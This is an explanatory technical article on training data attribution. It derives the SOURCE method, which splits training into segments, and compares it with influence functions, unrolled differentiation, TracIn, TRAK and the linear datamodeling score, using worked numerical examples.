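# Estimating the influence of training data by splitting training into segments (SOURCE and related methods)

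## Predicting what a model would do without some of its training data

Training data attribution estimates how a trained model's behaviour depends on individual training examples. The model is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these parameters in thousands of small steps to lower the loss, a measure of error on the training examples. For a given output, an attribution method gives each training example an attribution score, which estimates how much that example influenced the output. People use these scores to find mislabelled or poisoned data, choose what to train on, and work out why a model made a particular mistake.

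Two older families of methods compute the scores from gradients, the vectors of derivatives also used to train the model. Influence functions use only the finished model, while unrolled differentiation follows the training run step by step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced SOURCE, an intermediate method that divides the run into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as constant within each. All of these methods approximate the effect of retraining the model without some of its data.

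### Leave-one-out retraining

The experiment is to take one example out of the training set, train the model again, and measure what has changed. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, framed attribution in this counterfactual way for modern machine learning. The test input whose outcome one wants to explain is the query, q. The number that records the outcome is the measurement, f, for instance the loss on the query. If θ⋆ stands for the parameters after training on everything, the leave-one-out score of a training example zₘ is

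f(q, parameters after training without zₘ) − f(q, θ⋆).

When the measurement is the query loss, a positive score means that removing zₘ raises that loss, so zₘ was helping the model on the query.

Retraining once per example is infeasible for most models. CIFAR-10, a small image benchmark, has 50,000 training images, so it would need 50,000 further training runs. Even one run per example would not be enough, because training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order. Two runs on identical data therefore produce different models, with different losses on the same query. Removing one example often has a smaller effect than changing the random seed.

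In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured how noisy the effect of removing one training image is. They trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits and on 500 CIFAR-10 images, removed each training image in turn, and repeated everything from ten random initialisations, keeping the last five saved copies of each model. For every pair of training and test images, they then tested whether the effect of removal differed from zero. The p-values averaged 0.331 on the digits and 0.692 on CIFAR-10, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Fixing the initial parameters and varying only the order of the data lowered the averages to 0.025 and 0.487, so most of the noise came from initialisation. With data order again the only source of randomness, a larger network, a vision transformer with a small set of trainable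 weights, had a higher average of 0.786 on the same digits. All of these training sets are tiny, so each image is a far larger share of the data than it would be in practice.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), a small network learns to predict the strength of concrete, and the outcomes after removing different examples overlap so heavily that the leave-one-out correlation is close to zero. Comparing averages over a very large number of seeds still reveals the effect of removing an example, but this takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) includes a leave-one-out check on just 50 training examples that took 2,550 runs, with one model trained on all the data and 50 models trained with one example missing for each of 50 seeds. It took this many even though the paired runs shared their initial parameters and batch order to reduce noise.

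### Influence functions

An influence function replaces removal by a very small change of weight, for which calculus gives the answer without any retraining. Write the training objective as the average loss over N examples, and add a little extra weight ε for the example zₘ:

J(θ) + (ε/N) L(zₘ, θ), where J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ).

At ε = 0 this is the original objective, and at ε = −1 the example is gone. Let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise it. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

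∇J(θ(ε)) + (ε/N) ∇L(zₘ, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The first term gives H dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. The second gives (1/N) ∇L(zₘ, θ⋆). Hence dθ/dε = −(1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(zₘ, θ⋆), and a straight-line extrapolation to ε = −1 predicts that removal moves the parameters by

(1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(zₘ, θ⋆).

One more application of the chain rule turns the movement of the parameters into a change in the measurement. Leaving out the constant 1/N, which does not affect the order of the examples, the attribution score is

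∇f(q, θ⋆) · H⁻¹ ∇L(zₘ, θ⋆).

A model with a single parameter θ illustrates the error in the extrapolation. Let the training set be 1, 2, 3 and 10, and let the loss on a number x be ½(θ − x)². The best θ is the mean, 4. The second derivative is 1 and the gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing 10 shifts θ by −6/4 = −1.5. The mean of the remaining numbers is 2, so the true shift is −2. The estimate is too small by a quarter because the removed example was a quarter of the data. With 4,000 numbers, it would be too small by one part in 4,000.

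The derivation assumes that the objective has a single best set of parameters for every small change in a training example's weight, and that training has reached it. A strictly convex, twice-differentiable objective guarantees the first assumption. Both hold approximately for regularised logistic regression. Koh and Liang trained such a model on ten classes of handwritten digits and selected the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified test image. They then removed each image in turn and retrained the model. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

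Neural networks violate both assumptions. They have many different minima, and practitioners usually stop training before it reaches any of them. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the resulting discrepancy between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. The first arises because an influence function describes movement away from the present solution, whereas retraining starts afresh and may end near another minimum. The second comes from a term, discussed below, that practical versions add to keep the parameters close to their original values. The third arises if training stopped early, because some of the change on retraining then reflects further progress on the rest of the data. The last two are the errors from linear extrapolation and from approximating H⁻¹, and for most networks these were at least ten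 times smaller than the other three.

They concluded that influence functions estimate a different quantity rather well, which is roughly how the existing model would change if one adjusted it to do without the example while keeping its other predictions in place. This is a fair defence of using them to find mislabelled data, but it does not help someone who wants to know what retraining would produce. The three large parts of the gap between the estimates and retraining all come from ignoring how training went.

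### Curvature, damping and the Gauss-Newton Hessian

Most of the difficulty in using the formula, and much of what follows about SOURCE, concerns the matrix H. Its eigenvectors are directions in parameter space, and its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves along them. The parameters can move much farther along a flat direction than along a sharply curved one before the training loss rises noticeably. Multiplying a gradient by H⁻¹ divides its component along each eigenvector by the curvature there, so a component with curvature 100 shrinks to a hundredth of its size, while one with curvature 0.01 grows a hundredfold. This makes sense for the counterfactual, because moving in a flat direction barely raises the overall loss on the other examples. But it also turns small errors in small curvatures into large errors in the scores.

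Damping limits this growth by adding a positive number λ to every curvature before inverting, so that the divisor becomes σ + λ. With λ = 0.1, the component with curvature 0.01 grows about ninefold, and the one with curvature 100 barely changes. Adding λ has the same effect as adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ⋆‖² to the objective, which keeps the parameters close to where they were. The choice of λ affects more than numerical stability. Damping suppresses the low-curvature components, which Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, found essential to good influence estimates when they separated the components of the computation by curvature.

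Away from a minimum, some eigenvalues of H may be negative, and then the objective has no local minimum for the formula to describe. The usual remedy is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. The parameters affect the loss only through the network's outputs, and the true Hessian accordingly has two parts: one from the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs, and one from the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters. The Gauss-Newton Hessian keeps only the first:

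G = AᵀCA,

where A holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters and C the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For any direction v the curvature is v · Gv = (Av) · C(Av), which cannot be negative if the loss is convex in the outputs. Squared error and cross-entropy, the standard losses for regression and classification, both satisfy that condition. G may still have curvatures of exactly zero, so in practice one inverts G + λI, where I is the identity matrix.

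The size of the Hessian is the other obstacle. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and inverting it would take time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang avoided writing the matrix down. Multiplying a Hessian by a vector takes about as much computation as a gradient, and an iterative solver can approximate the inverse-Hessian-vector product H⁻¹∇f(q, θ⋆) using only such multiplications. One computes this product once per query and then takes its dot product with the gradient of every training example. Even so, as Wang and colleagues note, a good approximation for a single query can take thousands of iterations, and ranking a whole training set requires a gradient for each example.

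### Differentiating through the training run

Unrolled differentiation treats the training run as one long computation that outputs the final parameters, and differentiates through it. It does not assume that the final parameters are an optimum.

Take stochastic gradient descent, the simplest common training algorithm. At step k it draws a batch of B examples and moves the parameters against their average gradient, by an amount that the learning rate ηₖ sets:

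θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − (ηₖ/B) Σ ∇L(z, θₖ), summing over the examples z in the batch.

Suppose we give the example zₘ the weight 1 + ε wherever it appears in training. Setting ε = 0 gives the actual run, and setting ε = −1 gives the same run with zₘ contributing nothing. We can again use the derivative of the final parameters with respect to ε, evaluated at ε = 0, to make a linear prediction of the effect of removing zₘ.

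The weight acts on the final parameters through every step at which zₘ was in the batch. If it appeared δₖ times in the batch at step k, a small increase in ε pushes the parameters by −(ηₖ/B) δₖ gₖ per unit of ε, where gₖ is the gradient of the loss on zₘ at that moment. All the later steps then act on this push. To see how, differentiate the update rule with respect to θₖ. The result is the step Jacobian,

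Jₖ = I − ηₖHₖ,

where Hₖ is the Hessian of the loss on that batch. A displacement along a direction with curvature σ comes out of the step multiplied by 1 − ηₖσ. With a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 5 halves the displacement at every step, while a curvature of 0.01 leaves 99.9% of it. Carrying each push through all the remaining steps of a run of t steps, and adding up, gives

dθₜ/dε = − Σₖ (ηₖ/B) δₖ Jₜ₋₁ ⋯ Jₖ₊₂ Jₖ₊₁ gₖ.

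Removal means ε = −1, so the predicted parameter shift is this sum without its minus sign. The attribution score is the dot product of that shift with ∇f(q, θₜ).

The earlier example with four numbers shows how this estimate differs from an influence function's. Suppose training starts at θ = 0, uses all four numbers in each batch with a learning rate of 0.1, and stops after two steps at θ = 0.76, far from the optimum of 4. The number 10 has gradient −10 at the first step and −9.6 at the second, so removing its gradient shifts the parameter by −0.25 and then by −0.24. The second step also multiplies the first shift by 0.9, so the estimated total is −0.225 − 0.24 = −0.465. Running the two steps without the number 10 gives a true shift of −0.471. The influence function, computed at θ = 0.76 as though training had finished there, gives (0.76 − 10)/4 = −2.31, about five times the true shift.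 After a hundred steps, both methods give −1.50.

Besides early stopping, the sum accounts for the learning-rate schedule and when the example appeared during training, neither of which an influence function can represent. Like influence functions, though, the sum estimates the effect of removing an example completely by extrapolating linearly from an infinitesimal change in its weight.

*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) presented the early form of the method, called SGD-Influence. The algorithm avoids multiplying the matrices together by starting at the end of training with the vector u = ∇f(q, θₜ) and going through the steps in reverse. At each step, it takes the dot product of u with the gradient of each example in the batch, multiplies it by ηₖ/B, and adds the result to that example's score. It then replaces u with u − ηₖHₖu. One pass back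 through training scores the entire training set for one query, and each step needs only a Hessian-vector product.

The backward pass, however, requires the algorithm to store the batch, the learning rate and the full parameter vector at every training step. The largest model in the SOURCE experiments has 120 million parameters. One copy of them takes roughly half a gigabyte at 32-bit precision, so storing them at every step of a 10,000-step run would take nearly five terabytes.

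Hara and colleagues therefore tested accuracy on very small problems, with 200 training examples and networks with two layers of eight units. They compared estimated and true effects by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Their unrolling method, which follows every training step, scored 0.75, 0.45 and 0.45 with the networks on three datasets. Koh and Liang's influence functions, with a damping of 1.0, scored 0.54, 0.37 and 0.27. Unrolling was more accurate on all three datasets, but it did much worse with the networks than with logistic regression, where it scored 0.93 or more. Its error bound is also weaker for non-convex losses, such as those of the networks, because it can grow exponentially with the square root of the number of steps.

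For larger convolutional networks, they also tried retracing only the last of 20 passes over the data. This did about as well as the full version at identifying harmful images to delete, but it misses any effect an example had earlier in training. In 2024, Bae and colleagues reported that the largest model to which exact unrolling had been applied had about 300,000 parameters. More efficient methods of differentiating through training, such as *MAGIC* (2025), have since made larger models feasible.

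### TracIn and TRAK

Two further methods serve as the usual points of comparison. TracIn, from Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, starts from the observation that one small gradient step on zₘ lowers the loss on the query by about the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. Adding this up over a handful of checkpoints, the copies of the parameters saved during training, gives

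TracIn score = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇f(q, θᵢ) · ∇L(zₘ, θᵢ),

where i runs over the checkpoints. There is no Hessian in it and hence no step Jacobian. A push from early in training counts in full, even if later steps wiped it out.

Pruthi and colleagues designed their idealised score to divide the total fall in the query's loss over training among the examples responsible for it, not to predict the result of retraining. They argue that this is the better goal when the data contain duplicates. Deleting one of two identical examples probably changes nothing, so leave-one-out assigns neither any credit, although the pair may matter a great deal. The argument is sound, but it supports a different goal, and a method built for that goal may not accurately predict the effect of removing data.

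TRAK, from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, is closer to an influence function. It takes as its measurement the log-odds of the correct class, log(p/(1 − p)), and treats the network as linear in its parameters near the end of training, which turns the problem into logistic regression with gradients as inputs. A random matrix then compresses each gradient ∇f(z) to a few thousand numbers, φ(z). The scores of all training examples for one query come out together:

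TRAK scores = φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q.

Φ is the table of compressed gradients, with one row per training example, and Q is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 − pᵢ, which gives little weight to examples the model already gets right with confidence. The formula again combines a query gradient, an inverse curvature and a training gradient, with ΦᵀΦ used in place of a compressed Gauss-Newton Hessian. The sign is reversed because a positive TRAK score means that including the example raises the measurement. Park and colleagues then average over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, and set small scores to zero. The averaging, known as ensembling, also helps other attribution methods.

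The simplifications introduce different amounts of error. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses the case of fewer parameters than examples and finds that the leave-one-out formula for logistic regression adds negligible error. Treating the network as linear adds substantial error, but strongly influential examples still stand out from the rest. Too much compression can make even those examples hard to distinguish.

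### The linear datamodeling score

Comparing these methods requires a test whose results aren't dominated by noise. Park and colleagues devised one, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which removes many training examples at once so that the effect on the model is large. For one query, it works as follows.

1. Draw M random subsets of the training data, each containing the same fraction α of the examples, commonly half.
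2. Train the model on each subset R times with different seeds, and average the measurement on the query over those R models.
3. For each subset, predict the outcome by adding up attribution scores.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the M predictions and the M averaged outcomes, that is, the correlation between their rankings.

The reported figure is the average over many queries. Step 3 assumes that the effect of removing a group is the sum of the effects of removing its members. If each score represents the change from removing an example, the predicted effect is the sum of the scores of the examples left out. Park and colleagues use the opposite sign and add up the scores of the examples that stay in. This ranks the subsets in the same order, because the scores of all the examples have a fixed total.

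Suppose a training set has six examples, A to F, and a method gives them scores of 0.30, 0.20, 0.05, 0, −0.10 and −0.15 for the loss on some query. Five subsets each leave out three examples, and the loss for each subset is averaged over several retrained models.

| Examples left out | Sum of their scores | Average query loss after retraining | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
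| A, B, C | 0.55 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 |
| A, D, E | 0.20 | 0.71 | 2 | 3 |
| B, C, F | 0.10 | 0.78 | 3 | 2 |
| C, D, E | −0.05 | 0.60 | 4 | 5 |
| D, E, F | −0.25 | 0.64 | 5 | 4 |

Four of the ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4. Spearman's formula gives 1 − 6 × 4/(5 × 24) = 0.8. A perfect ranking would give 1, and attribution scores unrelated to the outcome would give a value near 0. The correlation depends only on order, so multiplying every attribution score by ten would not change it, which is why the constant 1/N could be dropped.

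Real evaluations are much larger. Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 half-size subsets. Bae and colleagues also used 100 subsets to evaluate SOURCE. The number of models per subset ranged from 5 for language tasks to 100 for small regression tasks, so each regression benchmark took 10,000 training runs. This much retraining is practical because the same retrained models serve for every query and every method under comparison. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) made the LDS the standard check in their open-source attribution library, and retrained the language model GPT-2 400 times to apply it.

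Randomness in both the retrained models and the attribution method adds noise to the LDS. The method may depend on the seed of the model it analyses or on a random projection. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) separates these two sources of noise, each of which can be reduced by averaging over seeds. Bae and colleagues found that the LDS of influence functions, TRAK and SOURCE rose as they trained more models per subset, even though the attribution methods were unchanged. A score of 0.5 from an experiment with five repeats is therefore not equivalent to 0.5 from one with a hundred, and comparisons are safest within a single experiment. The score also depends on the fraction α. When each subset leaves out only one example, the test becomes leave-one-out retraining averaged over seeds, and Bae and colleagues found that scores dropped sharply in this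 case.

Addition also limits what the LDS can measure. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that the LDS assesses additive scores. If two training examples are copies of each other, removing either one may have no effect while removing both has a large effect, and adding their individual scores cannot capture both results.

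## Replacing thousands of training steps with a few segments

SOURCE (Segmented Stationary Unrolling for Counterfactual Estimation) starts from the same derivative as exact unrolling but estimates its average over many possible training runs. Estimating that average requires only the typical gradient, curvature and learning rate in each of a few long segments of training, not the full record of one run. A few checkpoints are enough to estimate these quantities, and Bae and colleagues used six in most of their experiments. For their largest model, six checkpoints take up about three gigabytes, while saving the parameters at every step would take terabytes.

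### Averaging over batch orders

Unrolled differentiation predicts the shift in the final parameters by adding up the pushes from the example zₘ, each carried through the later steps. The number of times zₘ is in a batch (δₖ), its gradient at that step (gₖ) and the step Jacobians (Jₖ) all depend on the order in which the examples happened to arrive. With a different shuffle, zₘ would have come up at other steps, when the model had other parameters, and different updates would have followed. Bae and colleagues therefore take the average over batch orders, for which E stands below:

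(1) average shift = Σₖ (ηₖ/B) E(δₖ Jₜ₋₁ ⋯ Jₖ₊₁ gₖ).

The initial parameters stay fixed in this average because averaging over many initialisations would mix parameter vectors that lie far apart even though they describe equivalent networks. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameter vector but not the function the network computes.

The average also assumes that removing an example does not change what other data the model later trains on, which is true when the dataset is fixed. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) examines models whose behaviour influences the data they later learn from. In that setting, removing an example changes the distribution of future data as well as the path of training.

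Line (1) is an exact derivative, but using it to predict removal means extrapolating from a tiny change in an example's weight to a complete one. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting error in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* They removed single examples from single training steps, retrained, and compared the actual change in loss with an unrolled estimate that accounts for the optimiser. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001, 0.29 at 0.0001 and 0.21 at 0.001. The estimate treats each update as linear, so its errors grow with the step size and accumulate over the rest of the run. SOURCE approximates the same kind of derivative, so no choice of segments will remove this error.

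The rest of the derivation replaces the average in line (1) with a formula. Estimating that average directly would require training many times with different batch orders and unrolling every run, when unrolling even one run is already impractical for large models.

### Cutting the run into segments

Divide the run into L segments, each a block of consecutive steps. Two kinds of matter summarise what happens in a segment. The segment Jacobian S is the product of all its step Jacobians, so it converts a small displacement at the start of the segment into the displacement that remains at the end. The segment contribution r adds up the pushes that zₘ gives during the segment, each carried forward to the segment's end. With three segments, the number that Bae and colleagues used most often, line (1) becomes

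(2) average shift = E(S₃S₂r₁ + S₃r₂ + r₃).

This only regroups the terms. r₁ includes the effect that a push from early in training has by the end of the first segment, and S₂ and S₃ then carry that effect through the rest of the run. Using more segments adds more terms, and each segment's contribution is still multiplied by the Jacobians of all later segments.

The first approximation treats the segments as statistically independent, so that the average of a product becomes a product of averages:

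(3) average shift ≈ E(S₃)E(S₂)E(r₁) + E(S₃)E(r₂) + E(r₃).

In reality, each segment begins at the parameters where the previous one ended, so consecutive segments are correlated. Suppose half of all batch orders lead to a region where every segment multiplies a displacement by 0.9, and the other half to one where every segment multiplies it by 0.5. Two segments together then multiply it by 0.81 or 0.25, which averages 0.53. Multiplying the average factor for each segment instead gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The error is modest here even though the two segments are perfectly correlated, but it would grow if the factors differed more between runs.

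Bae and colleagues split the run into segments for two reasons. Some models train in explicit stages with different data or objectives, and the boundaries between stages are natural places to cut. Even within one stage, gradients and curvature change a good deal as the model learns, so a single average for the whole run would be crude.

### The segment Jacobian

Take one segment of K steps. Its average Jacobian E(S) is the average of a product of K matrices, one per step. The second approximation treats the steps as independent too:

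(4) E(S) ≈ the product of the K averages E(Jₖ), with later steps on the left.

Bae and colleagues distinguish two sources of randomness in line (4). The examples in each batch are chosen independently at each step, so this randomness is not a problem. The parameters are also random, because they depend on all earlier batches, and they hardly change from one step to the next. Hessians at neighbouring steps are therefore correlated, and line (4) ignores this correlation.

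The third approximation is the one that gives the method the word "stationary" in its name. It assumes that the Hessian has the same average H at every step of the segment, and that the gradient of zₘ has the same average g. Only the Hessian matters for the Jacobian:

(5) E(S) ≈ the product of the K matrices I − ηₖH.

Fourth, a single average learning rate η replaces the individual ones:

(6) E(S) ≈ (I − ηH)ᴷ.

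Fifth, a matrix exponential replaces the matrix power:

(7) E(S) ≈ exp(−ηKH).

The exponential of a matrix M is the limit of (I + M/n)ⁿ as n grows, just as for ordinary numbers. Since H is symmetric, exp(−ηKH) has the same eigenvectors as H, and each curvature σ becomes exp(−ηKσ). From here on, S means exp(−ηKH).

Lines (5) to (7) act on each eigenvector separately, so ordinary arithmetic is enough to check the last two approximations. Over a segment of 100 steps, in a direction with curvature 0.05, the exact product leaves 0.6056 of a displacement if the learning rate is 0.15 for the first half and 0.05 for the second. A constant rate of 0.1 leaves 0.6058, and the exponential gives 0.6065. Averaging the learning rate changes the result very little when the steps are small, because the result then depends almost entirely on the sum of the learning rates, which equals ηK.

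The exponential is less accurate where one step covers much of the distance to the minimum. If ησ is 0.5, two steps leave 0.25 of the initial displacement, while the exponential gives 0.37. After a hundred steps the difference no longer matters because both values are practically zero. The approximation fails once ησ exceeds 2, because plain gradient descent is then unstable in that direction and the displacement grows at every step, while the exponential still shrinks towards zero.

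### The segment contribution

Let k = 1, …, K index the steps of the segment, and let Mₖ be the product of the Jacobians of the segment's steps after step k. Then r = Σₖ (ηₖ/B) δₖ Mₖ gₖ, and computing its average requires the same approximations in the same order.

Independence separates the three random factors. If each batch is a random draw of B examples from a training set of N, then zₘ occurs on average B/N times in a batch. The batch size cancels:

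(8) E(r) ≈ (1/N) Σₖ ηₖ E(Mₖ) E(gₖ).

With a stationary Hessian and gradient and an average learning rate, each E(Mₖ) becomes a power of I − ηH. The last push in the segment passes through no further steps and the first passes through K − 1 of them, so

(9) E(r) ≈ (1/N) η (I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + … + (I − ηH)ᴷ⁻¹) g.

The sum in the large brackets is a geometric series. Multiplying it by ηH, which equals I − (I − ηH), cancels every term except the first and the last, and this gives a closed form without any further approximation:

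(10) E(r) ≈ (1/N) (I − (I − ηH)ᴷ) H⁻¹ g.

Finally, the exponential takes the place of the power once more:

(11) r = (1/N) (I − exp(−ηKH)) H⁻¹ g.

The calculation produces an inverse Hessian even though it doesn't assume that training reaches a minimum. Wang and colleagues explain that iterative solvers compute H⁻¹g by summing the same series, and that a segment stops after K terms. This makes r resemble a damped influence function.

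The contribution is well defined even in directions with no curvature, where H⁻¹ does not exist. The series in line (9) has K equal terms in such a direction, so the contribution is ηKg/N, and (1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ tends to the same ηK as σ goes to zero. A footnote in Bae and colleagues recommends a pseudoinverse for this case, which replaces the undefined 1/0 with 0. Taken literally, that would remove the contribution of a perfectly flat direction. The paper's scalar formula for r has the correct limit, so an implementation should use that instead.

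### From segments to an attribution score

Putting the pieces together for three segments, the predicted shift of the parameters is S₃S₂r₁ + S₃r₂ + r₃, and the attribution score of zₘ for the query q is

∇f(q, θₜ) · (S₃S₂r₁ + S₃r₂ + r₃).

Bae and colleagues evaluate the query gradient ∇f at the final parameters of one actual run. Ensembling over several runs also averages the score over initialisations.

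The factor 1/N should appear only once in this expression, and each r already includes it. Bae and colleagues define r with the factor included but also write 1/N in front of the chained sum. The conference version, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* by Bae, Lin and colleagues, has the same mistake. Wang and colleagues write a single 1/N outside the sum and none inside r, which is equivalent to the expression above. The extra factor is harmless when all the examples come from one training set, but it can matter when training has two stages.

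The expression is easiest to evaluate backwards from the end of training. The computation starts with the query gradient u = ∇f(q, θₜ) and takes its dot product with r₃. It then replaces u with S₃u, takes the dot product with r₂, and continues in this way to the first segment. Exact unrolling uses the same backward pass, but with thousands of steps instead of SOURCE's three. Quirke and colleagues' implementation, the first in an open-source library, estimates a Hessian for each checkpoint and then runs an approximate version of the backward pass.

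The small training set 1, 2, 3 and 10 allows a check against exact unrolling. The model has one parameter, its curvature is 1, and every batch contains all four numbers. Two steps with a learning rate of 0.1 form one segment, in which the gradient for the number 10 averages −9.8. Formula (11) predicts that removing this number shifts the parameter by

(1/4) × (1 − exp(−0.2)) × (−9.8) = −0.444.

Unrolling gave −0.465, and the true shift was −0.471. The exponential accounts for nearly all of the difference from unrolling, because there are only two steps. Replacing it with the power 0.9² gives −0.466.

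After a hundred steps the exponential causes little error, but a single segment is still inaccurate because it averages the gradient over the whole run. The gradient for the number 10 starts at −10 and settles at −6, with an average of −6.4, so one segment predicts a shift of −1.60. The correct derivative is −1.50, because later training has erased the effect of the large early gradients. Two segments of fifty steps each also give −1.50, because the second segment has an average gradient of −6.00 and its Jacobian multiplies the first segment's contribution by 0.007.

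The five approximations enter the derivation as follows.

| Approximation | Where it enters | What it neglects |
|---|---|---|
| Segments are independent | Line (3) | Each segment starts where the last one ended |
| Steps within a segment are independent | Lines (4) and (8) | Parameters, and so gradients and Hessians, are similar at neighbouring steps |
| Gradient and Hessian are stationary | Lines (5) and (9) | Their averages change during the segment |
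| One average learning rate per segment | Lines (6) and (9) | The schedule within the segment |
| Matrix exponential for matrix power | Lines (7) and (11) | Steps have a finite size |

Stationarity is the most doubtful of these assumptions for large models. Using more segments can reduce the resulting error but requires more compute. It doesn't reduce errors from correlations between steps or from extrapolating to complete removal.

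### Why the exact steps no longer matter

Formula (11) can be computed without a record of which examples were in which batch, because line (8) uses only the average of the count δₖ. This average is B/N for every example and every step.

Suppose the training set has 50,000 examples, the batch size is 500 and a segment lasts 1,000 steps. Each example comes up about ten times in the segment. SOURCE spreads these ten uses evenly over all 1,000 steps, as if each step contained a hundredth of the example. Two examples can get different scores only because their gradients differ, not because one came later.

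The error this introduces depends on the curvature. Consider a segment with 100 steps and a learning rate of 0.1. In a direction with curvature 0.05, a push at the first step keeps 61% of its size by the end of the segment, and a push at the last step keeps all of it. SOURCE in effect applies the average, 79%, to every use of an example. With curvature 0.5, the first push keeps only 0.6% and the last still keeps all of its size, while the average is 20%. That average could be far off for an example used once, at a known step.

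Deng and colleagues build on Hara and colleagues' unrolling method to study the effect of leaving an example out of the one step where it occurred. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* notes that researchers in this line of work reject the idea that attribution should ignore the order of the examples, and instead try to explain the effect of a single occurrence. This approach is better for investigating how one particular model came to be the way it is. The average effect across batch orders is more useful for predicting the result of retraining, because the new run will normally have a new batch order. The linear datamodeling score tests predictions about retraining.

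Bae and colleagues assume that each batch is drawn independently at random, with replacement. The count δₖ is then independent of the gradient gₖ, because the parameters at step k depend only on earlier batches. It is not quite independent of the later Jacobians, since having zₘ in the batch slightly changes the parameters that follow, but line (8) omits this effect. Most training code instead shuffles the data and goes through every example once before starting again. The average count is still B/N, so formula (11) stays the same, but the counts at different steps are no longer independent, because an example that has already come up in the current pass cannot come up again until the next.

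### Chaining two segments by hand

We can see what the chained sum does by looking at a single direction in parameter space. We assume two segments, each with ηK = 10 (for instance, 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1), and an average gradient of 1 for the example along this direction. We omit the factor 1/N because it doesn't affect the comparison.

First suppose that the curvature is 0.01 in both segments. Each segment then has

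r = (1 − exp(−0.1))/0.01 = 9.52 and S = exp(−0.1) = 0.905.

The second segment reduces the first segment's contribution to 0.905 × 9.52 = 8.61. Adding the second segment's own 9.52 gives a total of 18.13. If we treat the whole run as one segment with ηK = 20, the formula gives (1 − exp(−0.2))/0.01, which is also 18.13. Splitting a run therefore changes the result only if the gradient or curvature differs between the segments.

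If the curvature rises to 0.05 in the second segment, the first segment still contributes 9.52, but the second has S = exp(−0.5) = 0.607 and r = 7.87. The total is 0.607 × 9.52 + 7.87 = 13.64. A single segment can only use the average curvature of 0.03, which gives (1 − exp(−0.6))/0.03 = 15.04, about 10% too high.

| Curvature in segment 1 | Curvature in segment 2 | Two segments | One segment at the average curvature |
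|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 18.13 | 18.13 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 13.64 | 15.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 16.64 | 15.04 |

In the last row, the sharper curvature comes first, and the single segment now gives too small a value. High curvature late in training shrinks the pushes from both segments, but early in training it has no effect on later pushes. A single average can't represent this difference because it is the same in either order.

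### Optimisers other than plain gradient descent

The derivation so far assumes plain stochastic gradient descent. Many models, including nearly all large language models, use Adam or its variant AdamW, which scale each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Bae and colleagues extend SOURCE to such optimisers by multiplying the gradient by a matrix P, called a preconditioner, at every step. The step Jacobian becomes I − ηPH, and the same argument as before leads to

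S = exp(−ηKPH) and r = (1/N) (I − exp(−ηKPH)) H⁻¹ g.

The preconditioner P changes how quickly each direction decays but does not change the H⁻¹g at the end of the formula. A segment long enough for the exponential to vanish therefore gives H⁻¹g/N for any preconditioner.

This extension needs a sixth approximation, that P is constant within a segment. It also ignores that removing an example slightly changes P, and therefore the size of later steps, because Adam computes P from the gradients. Adam's momentum, a running average of past gradients, also spreads each example's effect over several steps.

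Deng and colleagues derived an unrolled estimate that follows both effects through an AdamW run, and compared it with one that treats the same run as plain gradient descent. Following both effects raised the rank correlation with retraining from 0.43 to 0.83 for the language model GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.00005, and from 0.12 to 0.51 for a small convolutional network on handwritten digits at a learning rate of 0.0001. Ignoring the optimiser can therefore make the estimate much less accurate. SOURCE, with its fixed P, lies somewhere between the two estimates, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement it captures.

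### Data from an earlier stage of training

Many models are trained on one dataset and then on another. For example, a developer may train a language model on general text and then fine-tune it on a narrower collection. Suppose the first stage uses N₁ examples and the second uses different ones. One may want to know how an example from the first stage affects the final model.

Make each stage a segment. For an example that belongs only to the first dataset, the average count is B/N₁ at every step of the first stage and zero at every step of the second. Its contribution r₂ is therefore zero, and only one term of the chained sum is left:

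predicted shift = (1/N₁) S₂ (I − exp(−η₁K₁H₁)) H₁⁻¹ g₁.

Everything to the right of S₂ is the response of the first stage, without its factor 1/N₁. The quantities with subscript 1 are averages over the first stage, so the example's gradient is needed only at checkpoints from that stage. The factor S₂ = exp(−η₂K₂H₂) accounts for the second stage, where H₂ is the Hessian of the loss on the second dataset. If a stage is long or changes a lot, one can cut it into several segments, and each segment's contribution is then multiplied by the S of every later segment in turn.

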